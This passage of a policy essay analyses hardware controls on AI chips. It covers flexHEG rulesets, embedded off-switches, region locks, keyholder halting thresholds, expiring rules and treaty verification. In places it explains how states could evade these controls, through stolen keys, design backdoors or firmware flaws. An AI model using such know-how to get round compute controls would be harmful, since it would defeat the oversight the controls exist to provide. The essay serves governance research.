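The baseline would help rival developers less. A state reduced to its baseline could keep its hospitals and banks running but could not train new frontier models, so a keyholder could still use a halt to build a lead in AI research. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept that limit indefinitely.

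A permanent baseline would also permit some dangerous work. Its designers could limit permitted clusters to roughly the computing power that criminals could get anyway, for instance by linking consumer chips. But algorithms improve, so a cluster that is harmless when the chips are made may be able to do much more later, and nobody could withdraw the permission.

Nobody can build a reliable baseline today, and Aarne and Petrie expect building one to be very challenging in early versions of flexHEG. One difficulty is that the chip has to determine the size of its cluster. Encrypted connections between chips might help, but the size of a local cluster is becoming a weaker limit on training. Ansari cites evidence that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but they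 show that separate clusters can work together without the fast links that a chip would try to detect.

Another safeguard, which Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, would let the rules loosen but never tighten. Keyholders would sign updates as usual, but the chips would never force an owner to install one. Owners would accept only updates that gave them more options, so nobody could later add a requirement to report to the authorities or a new off-switch.

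Ratchets need no new invention beyond the ruleset itself, but they have serious drawbacks. An owner who benefited from a security flaw in the original firmware could decline the repair. Governments could not add a rule in response to evidence of a new danger, so they would have a strong reason to make the first rules very strict and relax them later. Aarne and Petrie imagine this happening after a major AI accident. The new chips would block all work above a moderate size, and updates would gradually add exceptions for particular kinds of work.

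In that situation, a ratchet would protect permissions that owners already had but leave them dependent on keyholders for new ones. A company with a promising method that did not fit any exception would have to ask the keyholders for a new one, and they could favour applicants they liked. A ratchet is therefore a strong protection when the first rules are mild, but when they are strict it mainly stops keyholders from taking back permissions they have already granted.

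### Public rules with no secret lever

In a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, David Dalrymple, who originated flexHEG, defines the technology partly by what he thinks it must guarantee to the owner and the government (Dalrymple, 2025, *flexHEG*). The owner should be able to trust that the chip will never secretly expose or alter its data, whatever updates come later. The government should be able to trust that the chip will refuse forbidden work, even if the owner has help from a foreign state. The chip may block work only under disclosed policies, with no hidden way to shut someone down.

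Disclosure would make selective denial much harder to disguise. If every stop had to follow from a published policy, the owner of a stopped chip could identify the policy and challenge it.

A published policy can still be unfair. For example, Dalrymple suggests that the chips could support tradable permits to run advanced AI agents, capped at 50,000 worldwide. The rule would be public and treat everyone alike, but the richest companies could buy most of the permits.

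He also wants keyholders to be able to change policies quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, to respond to an AI catastrophe. At that speed, an owner might learn of a new rule only when it stopped the owner's work. Delaying ordinary changes would give owners time to object, but an emergency exception would probably attract the same abuse as any other emergency power. Policies would also remain partly secret, because Dalrymple accepts that they may include confidential data used to test models.

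Publishing signed policies requires only established cryptography. Proving that a chip has no hidden controls is much harder, since someone has to inspect the design and the finished hardware. Dalrymple is optimistic about securing software. He cites a project that DARPA, a US military research agency, ran from 2013 to 2017, which he believes showed that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs. He is less certain about securing hardware against physical attack.

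Open designs can contain hidden weaknesses too. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose that rival blocs each make a security processor to the same specification, and that the device lock if their results differ. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor alone. In their illustrative example, this raises overhead from 5% to 10%. Both blocs would still need to trust the part that compares the processors, and a dispute or fault could stop the chip.

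Dalrymple's last protection would let keyholders irreversibly give up some of their future powers. Petrie and colleagues doubted that early versions could include it. Aarne and Petrie add that a promise such as "future rules will not disadvantage particular states" is very hard to turn into a precise test that a chip could apply.

### Stops that cannot pick out one owner

Some designs would still let someone stop chips but make it harder to target particular ones. With a region lock, a chip shuts down unless it can confirm that it is close enough to an approved landmark server. Whoever owns the servers can decide where chips work, but Aarne and Petrie argue that the owner cannot single out individual devices.

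This protection works only if the server cannot identify which chip sent a request. Otherwise it could respond to some chips and ignore others. Each server must also cover many owners. If a landmark served only one data centre, turning it off would have the same effect as withholding that company's licence. Even a well-designed region lock would let the servers' owner cut off a whole country, so it protects a chip owner targeted within its own country better than it protects a state under foreign pressure.

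Location checks are among the cheapest controls. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. He rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no basic research. A lock that could survive a determined owner's attempts to remove it would need more development. Dalrymple suggests that satellites could broadcast signed signals so that a chip could work out its location without sending anything back, which would reduce the risk of surveillance.

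Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a more radical limit on selective use in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI chips would need three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Once published, the same signatures would work on every such chip in the world, so there would be no practical way to authorise one without authorising all the others. If any body refused to sign, all the chips would stop.

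A keyholder could not use this switch to silence a newspaper or ruin a competitor. It would also struggle to exempt its own army, and Buterin considers such exemptions a serious weakness of legal shutdowns. He thinks the nuisance of fetching a weekly signature would discourage extending the system to consumer devices. He would prefer to start with legal liability for harm, and would use the switch only in a critical period, to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. He regards it as a temporary measure because a laptop may be able to do the work of a supercomputer from five years earlier.

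Even a stop that treated every chip equally would affect some countries more than others. If only new chips had the control and installed compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a universal stop after two years would leave five American companies with up to about 70% of the compute still running. The control would not cover more than 90% of installed compute, the bottom of Buterin's target range, until the third year. A state that made its own uncontrolled chips could also welcome a stop that disabled its rivals' chips.

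The other drawback of a universal stop is that it would interrupt harmless work along with dangerous work. Keyholders could not deny signatures to only a few stolen chips. Buterin treats the all-or-nothing design mainly as a protection against abuse, but it would also make the switch too disruptive for most ordinary enforcement. Critics of off-switches might consider that limit an advantage.

The signatures use ordinary cryptography. Each chip would also need a protected clock, or something similar, to tell this week's signature from last week's. Engineers could probably build a weak version into the firmware of existing chips, but a version that resists a hostile owner with years of physical access would need new hardware.

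### An off-switch spread through the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detail on how to make a switch hard to remove, but its design has no built-in limit on selective use. It proposes placing thousands of tiny security blocks throughout an AI chip. Each block performs a small but essential task, such as directing data to the right place, but only while it holds an allowance.

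The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to an authoriser, who signs a licence for that number. Once the block has checked the signature, it adds to its allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. The owner cannot reuse an old licence because the block generates a new random number each time.

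An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks this transistor budget looks tight once designers add the kinds of protection used in bank cards. He judges that hardware off-switches need research and development.

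Petrie leaves open who the authoriser would be, mentioning national regulators or the members of an international agreement. Two technical choices affect how much power the authoriser would have.

In one design, the manufacturer would fix the public keys permanently in the circuit. This prevents anyone from quietly substituting their own key, but it also prevents anyone from transferring control of existing chips by changing the keys stored in them. If the authorising government became authoritarian, it would keep its power over those chips as long as it held the private keys. Dalrymple instead wants a group of keyholders that can vote to change its own membership.

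The authoriser issues each licence in response to a request from one block on one chip, so it can serve one owner and ignore another. It would also have to issue two billion licences a day if there were a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and every block needed two licences a day. Under Buterin's scheme, three signatures a week would serve any number of chips.

Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences and bypass the control, while everyone else remained subject to it. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends storing backups in several places, requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys, and giving different batches of chips different keys. Separate keys would limit the damage from a theft, but could also make it easier to target whoever bought a particular batch.

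A stop could also be partial. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that slow an AI system when someone suspects that it is dangerous but isn't sure. They regard a full shutdown as a single point of failure that also disrupts harmless work. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100 chip, making one kind of memory eight times slower to respond cut the speed at which a language model wrote its answers by 80%, but hardly affected how fast it read prompts. Cutting the same memory to an eighth of its size mainly slowed the reading of prompts instead.

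Slowing a chip does less harm than stopping it. That is an advantage in an uncertain emergency, but it may also make slowing easier to abuse. A government that would not dare to shut down a foreign competitor's data centre might slow it by 10% and deny responsibility. The competitor would have to rule out many ordinary causes before it could complain convincingly. Public logs of every slowdown would help, and would matter more than logs of full stops, which everyone notices.

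### When one side alone escapes

Controls can concentrate power when they fail as well as when someone misuses them. A ruleset appeals to rival states mainly because none of them can abandon it alone. This becomes dangerous if one state secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips. Its rivals would still be bound, and if changing the rules required that state's signature, it could refuse to release them.

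If the rules also expired at regular intervals, the state that had escaped could do more damage. It could refuse to sign any new version, wait for its rivals' chips to lock, and keep using its own. Aarne and Petrie recommend letting a smaller number of keyholders extend the current rules so that one state cannot cause such a shutdown. This would keep everyone's chips running, but the state's rivals would still have to follow the old limits.

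In an invented example, two equal states can each do 100 units of AI research a month but have agreed to do only 10. One breaks the agreement and does 100, and the other finds out after a month. By then, the first state is 90 units ahead.

Under a verification-only agreement, the second state can immediately return to full speed. After a year, the cheating state has done 1,200 units and its rival 1,110, a lead of about 8%. Under a ruleset that the rival cannot escape or change, the rival has done only 120, a tenth as much as the cheating state. The cheating state would then have a correspondingly higher chance of winning the race, which is why Aarne and Petrie expect verification-only agreements to be more stable in most circumstances.

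The comparison assumes that someone discovers the breach. If the cheat forged its proofs and nobody noticed for a year, it would have the same tenfold advantage under either arrangement. Recovery would still be faster under verification-only controls, but states would need intelligence agencies, inspections and chip registries to detect secret programmes even if the verification hardware seemed to be working.

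If a verification-only agreement collapsed, every member would already own a large stock of unrestricted chips, so a sudden race could start in which everyone tried previously forbidden methods at once. Neither side would gain a large head start, but the risk of losing control of AI might rise sharply. A ruleset could slow this collapse. It would also be the safer choice if breaking the rules for a few hours could give one side decisive control, although Aarne and Petrie do not currently find that plausible.

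How quickly a state could escape depends on the kind of weakness it found. Altering chips one at a time takes skilled work, and Ansari considers it implausible for thousands of chips, even for a powerful state. He worries more about a weakness introduced during design or manufacturing, because it could affect an entire production run. Aarne and Petrie warn that a flaw in software or firmware might quickly free a very large number of devices. The more uniform a country's chips are, the greater the danger that one discovery frees all of its compute.

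States could reduce the lead that a cheat gains from breaking a ruleset by binding themselves for short periods. In the example, suppose each state's chips became unrestricted after three months unless that state renewed the limits. If the rival let its limits lapse, it would do 30 units in the first three months and 900 in the remaining nine, for a total of 930. The cheat's lead over the year would be about 29%, far less than the tenfold gap under a permanent ruleset. However, any state could leave openly every three months, so the agreement would again depend on each side wanting to stay.

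An off-switch could fail just as unevenly if one state stole the keys or removed the switch from its own chips. That state could then run its own chips freely and might still help decide whether its rivals could run theirs. A failed location check matters much less. It lets smugglers get chips past export bans, but owners who follow the rules can still respond.

Older chips would reduce the harm from any of these failures for some countries. Gomes notes that chips without the full controls would keep running for years, and that engineers might add only some of the functions to them. A state with many of these chips could keep using them after its newer ones locked. Most of them would belong to the countries that already lead in AI.

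### What engineers can build now

Most of the safeguards above would need hardware that does not exist yet. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale in April 2026, and the table gives examples from each step.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | On-site inspection, monitoring of electricity use, export controls, cloud companies refusing customers |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Software location checks, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
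| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, flexHEG's verifiable claims, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Requiring several parties' signatures for a training run, networking limits built into chips |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are mainly in the bottom two rows. Existing products show why. Some Nvidia chips can already attest to what software they are running, but in the products Ansari reviewed this worked only for single chips, while frontier training uses thousands together. The H100 also has counters that record operations, but Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults, so they are a poor basis for an agreement between states that expect each other to cheat.

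Ansari based his ratings on published research and did not test any hardware. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating, so some mechanisms may be more developed than he suggests. He also argues that perfect security is the wrong standard. For companies and criminals, breaking a control only has to cost more than obeying it. For states, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence, as with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections of nuclear sites. This is encouraging for verification-only controls, but a ruleset or an off-switch has to keep working after a state stops caring about being caught.

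Even a finished design would take years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add integrated flexHEG hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment to begin by 2027, in time for a major expansion of data centres, but Ansari still found no mature version in 2026.

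Cost may be a smaller obstacle than time. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers could tolerate a cost increase of 1% or 2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from political leaders. For a $10 billion data centre, these increases would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion.

The controls that one government or chipmaker could use alone are likely to be ready before those that would let rivals check each other as equals or guarantee owners a minimum of computation. The US government can already restrict exports, and software location checks could follow soon. Petrie regards a firmware off-switch on existing security hardware as the fastest hardware-backed off-switch to deploy, although it would be weaker than the embedded version. A country that adopted each control as soon as it became available could therefore strengthen its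 hold over other countries' chips years before it could offer them reliable proof about its own.

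## Who holds the keys and how many must agree to stop chips

A chipmaker, one government, several governments or an international body could sign a chip's operating licence. People who propose chip-level controls often answer fears of abuse by promising to share control among several keyholders. That promise is too vague to judge because it leaves out how many keyholders must agree to stop the chips. One system might let any keyholder stop them alone, while another with the same keyholders might keep them running until all agree to stop them.

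### A single company or government

Chipmakers would be the easiest keyholders to set up, since they already sign the firmware for their chips. A chipmaker could start issuing licences without a treaty and could react quickly to a theft. But it could also stop the chips of customers that compete with it. Google and Amazon, for example, buy Nvidia's chips while developing their own.

If a company held the keys, in practice either it or its government could stop the chips. According to Gomes, the US government agreed in August 2025 to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A company that depends on such deals would find it hard to refuse an official who asked it to withhold a licence.

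A government could also hold the keys itself. In a democracy, courts and elections might restrain it, although foreign owners of the chips would have no vote. Its policy could also change abruptly. In January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the computing power companies could export to many countries, and it withdrew the rule in May. That reversal affected future purchases, but if chips had needed monthly licences from Washington, a similar change could have affected machines foreign buyers had already installed.

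Gomes cites the researcher Lennart Heim, who observed in 2024 that a remote off-switch could discourage even allied countries from using the chips. Buterin objects that governments usually discuss hardware controls as part of export policy, which assumes that one side is trustworthy and the other is not. He criticises a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States race to a decisive lead and then make China accept a limit on its chips. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and would rather limit everyone equally.

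Alternatively, each government could hold the keys to the chips on its own territory, so that no foreign power could switch them off. But the licences would not restrain a government that wanted to run a dangerous project, because it would renew them itself.

### Two meanings of shared control

Under Plan A, either the United States or China could halt the chips in licensed data centres. Aarne and Petrie compare this kind of mutual veto to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. With a mutual veto, a state would refuse a signature instead of attacking a data centre, and its rival could do the same in response. The deterrent works best when both would lose about equally. If AI chips produced 40% of one country's output and 5% of the other's, and each country shut down the other's chips, the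 first would lose eight times as large a share of its output.

Countries without keys would have no such deterrent. A data centre in Brazil that needed only an American licence would depend on the goodwill of one foreign government. Under Plan A's rule it would depend on two, and since either could halt it, the second keyholder would make a stop easier.

The opposite rule would require both governments to agree before any chip stopped. The Brazilian data centre would then be safe unless Washington and Beijing both wanted to close it. But neither government could use the switch against the other's AI projects, because the target would refuse.

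The same choice exists for any number of keyholders. If a chip needs signatures from *s* of *n* keyholders to keep running, the halting threshold is

*n* − *s* + 1.

This is the smallest number of keyholders who can stop the chip by refusing to sign.

| Arrangement | Signatures needed to run | Halting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One company or one government | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Plan A's rule for the United States and China | In effect, 2 of 2 | 1 |
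| Buterin's weekly signatures | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| A majority of five states | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| A flexHEG option, with three states as an example | 1 of 3 | 3 |

Any one of Buterin's three signers could stop every industrial AI chip by not signing, so requiring three signatures is not necessarily safer than requiring one. He accepts this because he wants to make a global pause possible. Aarne and Petrie suggest the last arrangement in the table to prevent abuse. A licence from any one of a set of major states would be enough to keep chips running, so all of those states would have to cooperate to disable anyone's chips.

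Supporters of shared control can easily confuse a rule that several parties must agree to stop chips with a rule that several parties must agree to let them run. Gomes recommends the first rule, under which nobody could slow chips or revoke licences without authorisation from several parties. To show how this could work, he cites a proposal by Sastry and colleagues in which chips carry out instructions only after several parties have signed them. But that is the second rule, and it lets any one of those parties stop a chip by refusing to sign.

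The proposal that Gomes cites compares chip controls to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. Requiring several people to agree is the cautious choice for nuclear weapons because using one is dangerous and doing nothing is safe. But if the people who control AI chips fail to agree, a dangerous training run could continue or a country's hospitals could lose their AI services, depending on whether the chips run or stop by default.

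The number of signatures required also affects security. If every keyholder must sign, a thief needs all the keys to run chips without permission, but an attacker can stop all the chips by destroying every copy of one key. If any one signature is enough, the system can keep working with only one key left, but a thief who steals a single key can license any chip.

### A worked example

Suppose three keyholders decide independently. Over ten years, each has a 10% chance of wanting to stop someone's chips for an abusive reason. If a stop becomes necessary for safety, each has a 20% chance of refusing. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

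With a halting threshold of two, an abusive stop happens if at least two keyholders want it:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

A needed stop fails if at least two refuse:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

| Halting threshold | Chance of an abusive stop | Chance that a needed stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Moving from one to three almost eliminates abuse, but a needed stop then fails nearly half the time. Two is a reasonable compromise with these inputs, but whether it is the best choice depends on how likely an emergency is and how bad it would be to miss one. Let *w* be the chance that a stop becomes necessary, multiplied by how many times worse a failed stop would be than an abusive one. The expected harm is then

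chance of abuse + *w* × chance of failure.

A threshold of one does the least harm when *w* is above about 2.5, a threshold of two when it is between about 0.07 and 2.5, and a threshold of three when it is below about 0.07. People who agree about how governments behave can therefore still prefer different thresholds. For example, someone who expects a 10% chance of an emergency and thinks a failed stop would be ten times as bad as an abusive one has a *w* of 1 and should choose two. If they thought it would be a hundred times as bad, *w* would be 10 and they should choose one. Someone who puts the chance of an emergency at 1% and considers the two harms equal has a *w* of 0.01 and should choose three.

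The results also depend heavily on whether the keyholders act independently. Two of them might be close allies who always act together, or all three might respond to the same pressure.

| Halting threshold | Abusive stop: two act as one | Abusive stop: all act as one | Failed stop: two act as one | Failed stop: all act as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
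| 3 | 1% | 10% | 36% | 20% |

When two of three keyholders must agree, a firm alliance between two of them raises the chance of abuse from 2.8% to 10%, the same as if one keyholder had sole control. If all three act as one, the number required to agree makes no difference.

A partial link between keyholders also makes an abusive stop much more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the three act as one and an 80% chance that they decide independently. With a threshold of three, the chance of an abusive stop is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. That is still low, but it is about 20 times the 0.1% chance for independent keyholders.

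Keyholders' decisions are likely to be linked. A false report of a rogue AI could alarm every government at once, and leaders who otherwise disagree may all want to keep new competitors out of AI. Keyholders can also trade favours. If the United States offered a concession on tariffs, China might sign a stop against a target it had no interest in. Buterin wants three international bodies as signers, at least one of them without military ties, which might make their judgments more varied, but the same few governments could fund or staff all three.

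A stop could also fail because its target holds a key. The states with the most advanced AI would probably insist on being keyholders, and a dangerous project is most likely to be in one of them. A government running such a project would refuse to stop it. If there were three keyholders and all three had to agree, the stop would always fail. If two had to agree, both of the other keyholders would be needed, and under the same illustrative inputs the stop would fail 36% of the time. If one were enough, either of the others could act alone, and the stop would fail 4% of the time.

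A key also protects its holder from abuse. With a threshold of two, the chance of an abusive stop against a keyholder is 1%, because both of the others would have to want it. The chance for a country without a key is 2.8%. With a threshold of three, the risk to a keyholder is zero because it can refuse. Unanimity is therefore best for states with keys, but it makes the switch almost useless against the states most able to build dangerous AI.

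### Rules that expire

States that share a ruleset need a way to change it, and Aarne and Petrie work out a basic procedure in an appendix. Each device would contain the built-in public keys of a small number of approvers, probably major states or groups of states. Every approver would have to sign any new rule, which would make it hard for one country to use the rules for its own political ends.

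If every approver must agree, each added approver makes a new restriction harder to pass. If each had an independent 80% chance of accepting a proposed restriction, three would all accept it 51% of the time, five 33% and ten 11%. Aarne and Petrie note that the approver most tolerant of risk would effectively decide how much risk everyone had to accept. If the existing rules were strict, any approver could instead block attempts to relax them, including an approver that was behind in AI and wanted to hold its rivals back.

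The devices must also install the rules that the approvers sign. Without a deadline, a state could delay an update until its rivals had installed it, and then be the only one still able to do what the new rule prohibited. Aarne and Petrie would therefore make every update expire after a set time, perhaps three months, tracked by a clock on the device. The first versions might last only one month, so engineers could repair faults quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began to advance so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

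Expiry solves the problem of late installation but gives each approver leverage over the others. If the approvers cannot agree on the next update, all the devices lock when the current one expires. The approval requirement is meant to stop one state from imposing new rules, but it would also let one state stop the chips by refusing to sign until the others made a concession, perhaps on an unrelated matter.

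Aarne and Petrie's solution is to require every approver's agreement for new rules but let a smaller number, such as a majority, extend the current ones. With five approvers, three signatures would keep the chips running, so the chips would stop only if three approvers refused. The protection is weaker with an even number. A majority of four approvers is three, so two could block an extension to force concessions. With three approvers, two could also block an extension and make demands of the third.

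Letting any one approver extend the rules would remove the hostage problem, but it would make cheating easier. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter update after a serious accident, and one of them then secretly signs an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. The devices there cannot detect that a newer update exists, so they continue under the old rules.

Requiring more signatures for an extension would prevent this, but would partly bring back the hostage problem. Chips could instead attest to which version they were running, although a state might claim that some chips had gone missing in transit. The most technical remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a separate flexHEG device, which would number everything it signed and would not sign two versions that could be valid at the same time. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

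A milder penalty for expiry would also give the hostage-taker less leverage. In Gomes's scheme, a chip that missed a periodic check would lose some capabilities but keep running.

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto as it is. Advanced AI could endanger everyone, so perhaps research on it should continue only while every major party consents. They think this would be most practical if research and services ran on separate chips, so that a veto would stop new development without interrupting services. Such a veto would be much less useful for blackmail, but it could still lock in countries' relative positions in AI, because a state that was ahead when research stopped would keep what it had already built.

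### Weighted votes and smaller states

Members of an agreement could decide by vote instead of by consensus. If they have 100 votes between them and a new rule needs 70, a state with 31 votes can block it alone. Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block as *n* − *k*, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number required to pass a rule. That formula gives 30 here, which is one too few, because the other members would still have the 70 votes they needed.

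The number of votes needed to pass a rule determines whether the smaller members have any influence. If a rule needed 70 of 100 votes, the United States and China could each veto it with 31. Together they would have 62 and would need at least eight more from the other members, whose 38 votes could also block a rule if they stayed united. If a rule needed only 60 votes, each of the two powers would need 41 to keep its veto. Together they would then have 82 and could pass anything they agreed on, so the other members' 18 votes would never affect the outcome.

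Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules. Otherwise, other states could combine against them. But a majority able to overrule any single state could restrain one that was becoming dominant. States might accept the risk of being overruled if none of them knew in advance which state it would be. That seems unlikely in AI at present, because the United States has a large lead in computing power and could expect to be the target.

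Large multinational companies might also have enough leverage to get votes of their own. A chipmaker or AI developer with a vote could help set the limits on its competitors, which would bring a private interest into a system that governments had justified as protection against danger.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one key in a system of approvers, which would give them a reason to join. Each state's power would depend on how the group decided whether to sign. If 50 states decided by majority, 26 could decide how the key was used, and the other 24 would have no separate protection. If they needed unanimity, any one of them could block a rule for the whole world. Larger powers would also have an incentive to win over the deciding members with aid or trade.

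Gomes proposes a different role for regional organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur, which would check attestations, settle disputes and adapt standards to local law. He worries that poorer countries might otherwise receive a system they "can use but cannot govern". Regional checking would make it harder for a major power to invent a violation, but it would give regions less power than a right to refuse rules. A region that found no violation would still need a key, or the help of a keyholder, to keep its chips running.

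Gomes would also separate finding a violation from punishing it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. The agency's board can report a country to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, but the agency does not impose trade restrictions. His scheme for AI would begin with required repairs and closer monitoring. Continued violations would lead to suspended certification, and serious ones would go to a multilateral enforcement body. The accused would have time to answer at each step, which would help prevent abuse but could be too slow in an emergency. The Security Council would also be a poor model for deciding when to stop chips, because any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto action against itself.

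Voting rights would matter less if some members could leave. A country that could make its own advanced chips could gradually escape a rule it opposed by producing chips without the controls, although Aarne and Petrie expect the other members to have time to react. A country that depended on imports could not do this, so the same number of votes would protect it less.

### Who controls the design

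Voting rules protect a chip's owner only if the chip enforces them. Anyone who put a backdoor into the chip would become an undeclared keyholder. An agreement might require three governments to approve a stop, but a government with a backdoor could act alone and might be able to make the stop look like a fault.

Existing commercial security designs are a quick starting point, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that rival states would trust them for long. Manufacturers built them to resist ordinary commercial threats, often under pressure to release the next chip quickly, and buyers can seldom judge their security. Some are also so closely tied to one company's other components that a government could not easily require competitors to copy them.

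Open projects such as OpenTitan, which develops a security chip, and seL4, a small operating-system core, show how a more transparent design could work. Outsiders can inspect such designs but may still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that states that distrust each other design the most sensitive parts together and explain every choice. A participant who wanted an odd feature would have to show why it was better than the alternatives. This process matters most for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because engineers can check software and chip logic with mathematical methods that work much less well on physical defences.

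Gomes wants open standards for how chips present their proofs, but would let companies keep their implementations proprietary and patent them. That might encourage investment, and buyers could switch between compatible products. But rival states would probably reject it because outsiders couldn't check the proprietary parts for backdoors.

If two blocs could not design a chip together, they could fall back on duplicate security processors, one from each bloc, whose results must match. Aarne and Petrie argue that countries outside both blocs could then trust the device too, unless the blocs colluded. Their argument holds for a backdoor that secretly approves forbidden work, but not for one that stops the chip. Either bloc could make its own processor deliberately give a wrong answer, and the mismatch would lock the device, so the design would have a hidden halting threshold of one bloc.

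Each bloc could also build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong motive to make them hard to break. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for enclosures but not for the processors that check licences, because the bloc that made those could hide a way to restrict its rival. For an enclosure that everyone must trust, they suggest placing one inside another, each made by a different bloc.

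A sound design also has to survive production. Representatives of each bloc could watch the factories, and a separate organisation could test the processors. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they sample a share *p*, the chance of selecting at least one of *n* altered devices is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Aarne and Petrie use a sampling rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one device from a group of 1,000 altered ones, and a 95% chance with 3,000. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a hidden off-switch in a whole country's chips, which would require altering a great many of them. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10%, and a thief might need just one to copy a valuable model, so sampling is a poor defence against attacks that need only a few. Sampling also cannot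 reveal a weakness in the agreed design, because every device would match that design.

Buyers could receive random devices from different batches, so nobody could send an altered batch to a chosen country. Aarne and Petrie would also publish the production process and pay outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise concludes that rival states would need to audit the hardware and software together to rule out secret backdoors. It also mentions neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard jointly for their most sensitive work. The parties could then rely less on trusting the chips, but they would have to trust the building. The host country could still cut the building's power or seize it, which would give that country some control over the chips.

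### What governments have agreed

Governments have some experience with conditional access to technology, but usually one country has set the conditions. Since 2007, the US Validated End User programme has let approved organisations, initially in China, receive certain sensitive goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they accept monitoring and limits on use. Gomes sees the programme as a precedent for trading access for verified compliance. It is a weaker precedent for shared control because the United States decides who qualifies.

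Rival governments would also have to agree that the technology works. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether hardware could support verification between states. The most optimistic experts it cites expected large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. The board's findings do not commit the UN or its members.

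American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Regular contact could let one government ask the other about an apparent emergency before acting on a false alarm, which would be useful however many parties must agree to stop chips. But the November agreement included no means of verification, and neither it nor the Geneva talks gave either government a key to the other's chips.

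## Whether sharing control among states protects people inside them

If the United States and China gave each other keys, each government would gain some protection from the other. People and companies inside either country might gain none, because such a treaty would bind each state as a single party and let it decide how to treat its own people. The treaty could therefore balance power between states while giving each government more power over its own citizens.

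Operating licences could have this effect if the government of the country where a chip is located signs that chip's licence, as in the version that Aarne and Petrie discuss. Suppose two rivals adopt this version in a treaty that caps each country at one million licensed AI chips. Neither can switch off the other's chips, and each can audit the other's total. But if companies in one country apply for 1.5 million licences, their government has to refuse a third of them, so officials can turn a company down without the excuse they would need if there were no cap. Foreign auditors care only about the total, so they have no reason to object if the government favours a minister's friends or refuses a company that is suing it.

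Officials would have less discretion if companies could buy and sell the licences. In the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's designers says it relies on several such cap-and-trade schemes to keep regulation as close to a market as possible. Tradable licences would make favouritism harder, but a government that could refuse to renew them would still have power over each owner.

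A treaty that only verified large training runs would give states much less power over their own people. A few developers would have to prove that their biggest runs had stayed under a limit, but a hospital or newspaper using finished models would not have to prove anything or hold a licence that could be revoked. However, the treaty would not stop AI systems from doing research on their successors. To close that gap, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary data centres too. A treaty that gives states a more complete guarantee about each other therefore tends to require more monitoring of their own people's computing.

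### Plan A's protections at home

Plan A extends to ordinary data centres, and its designers tried to limit what governments could do there. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Congress, as well as the president, would help control the pace of AI, though he does not explain how. Congress would have to insist on that role. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* describes an administration that sidelined Congress on nearly everything else before giving it a list of suggestions on AI. China has no equivalent check, since its legislature and courts answer to the Communist Party.

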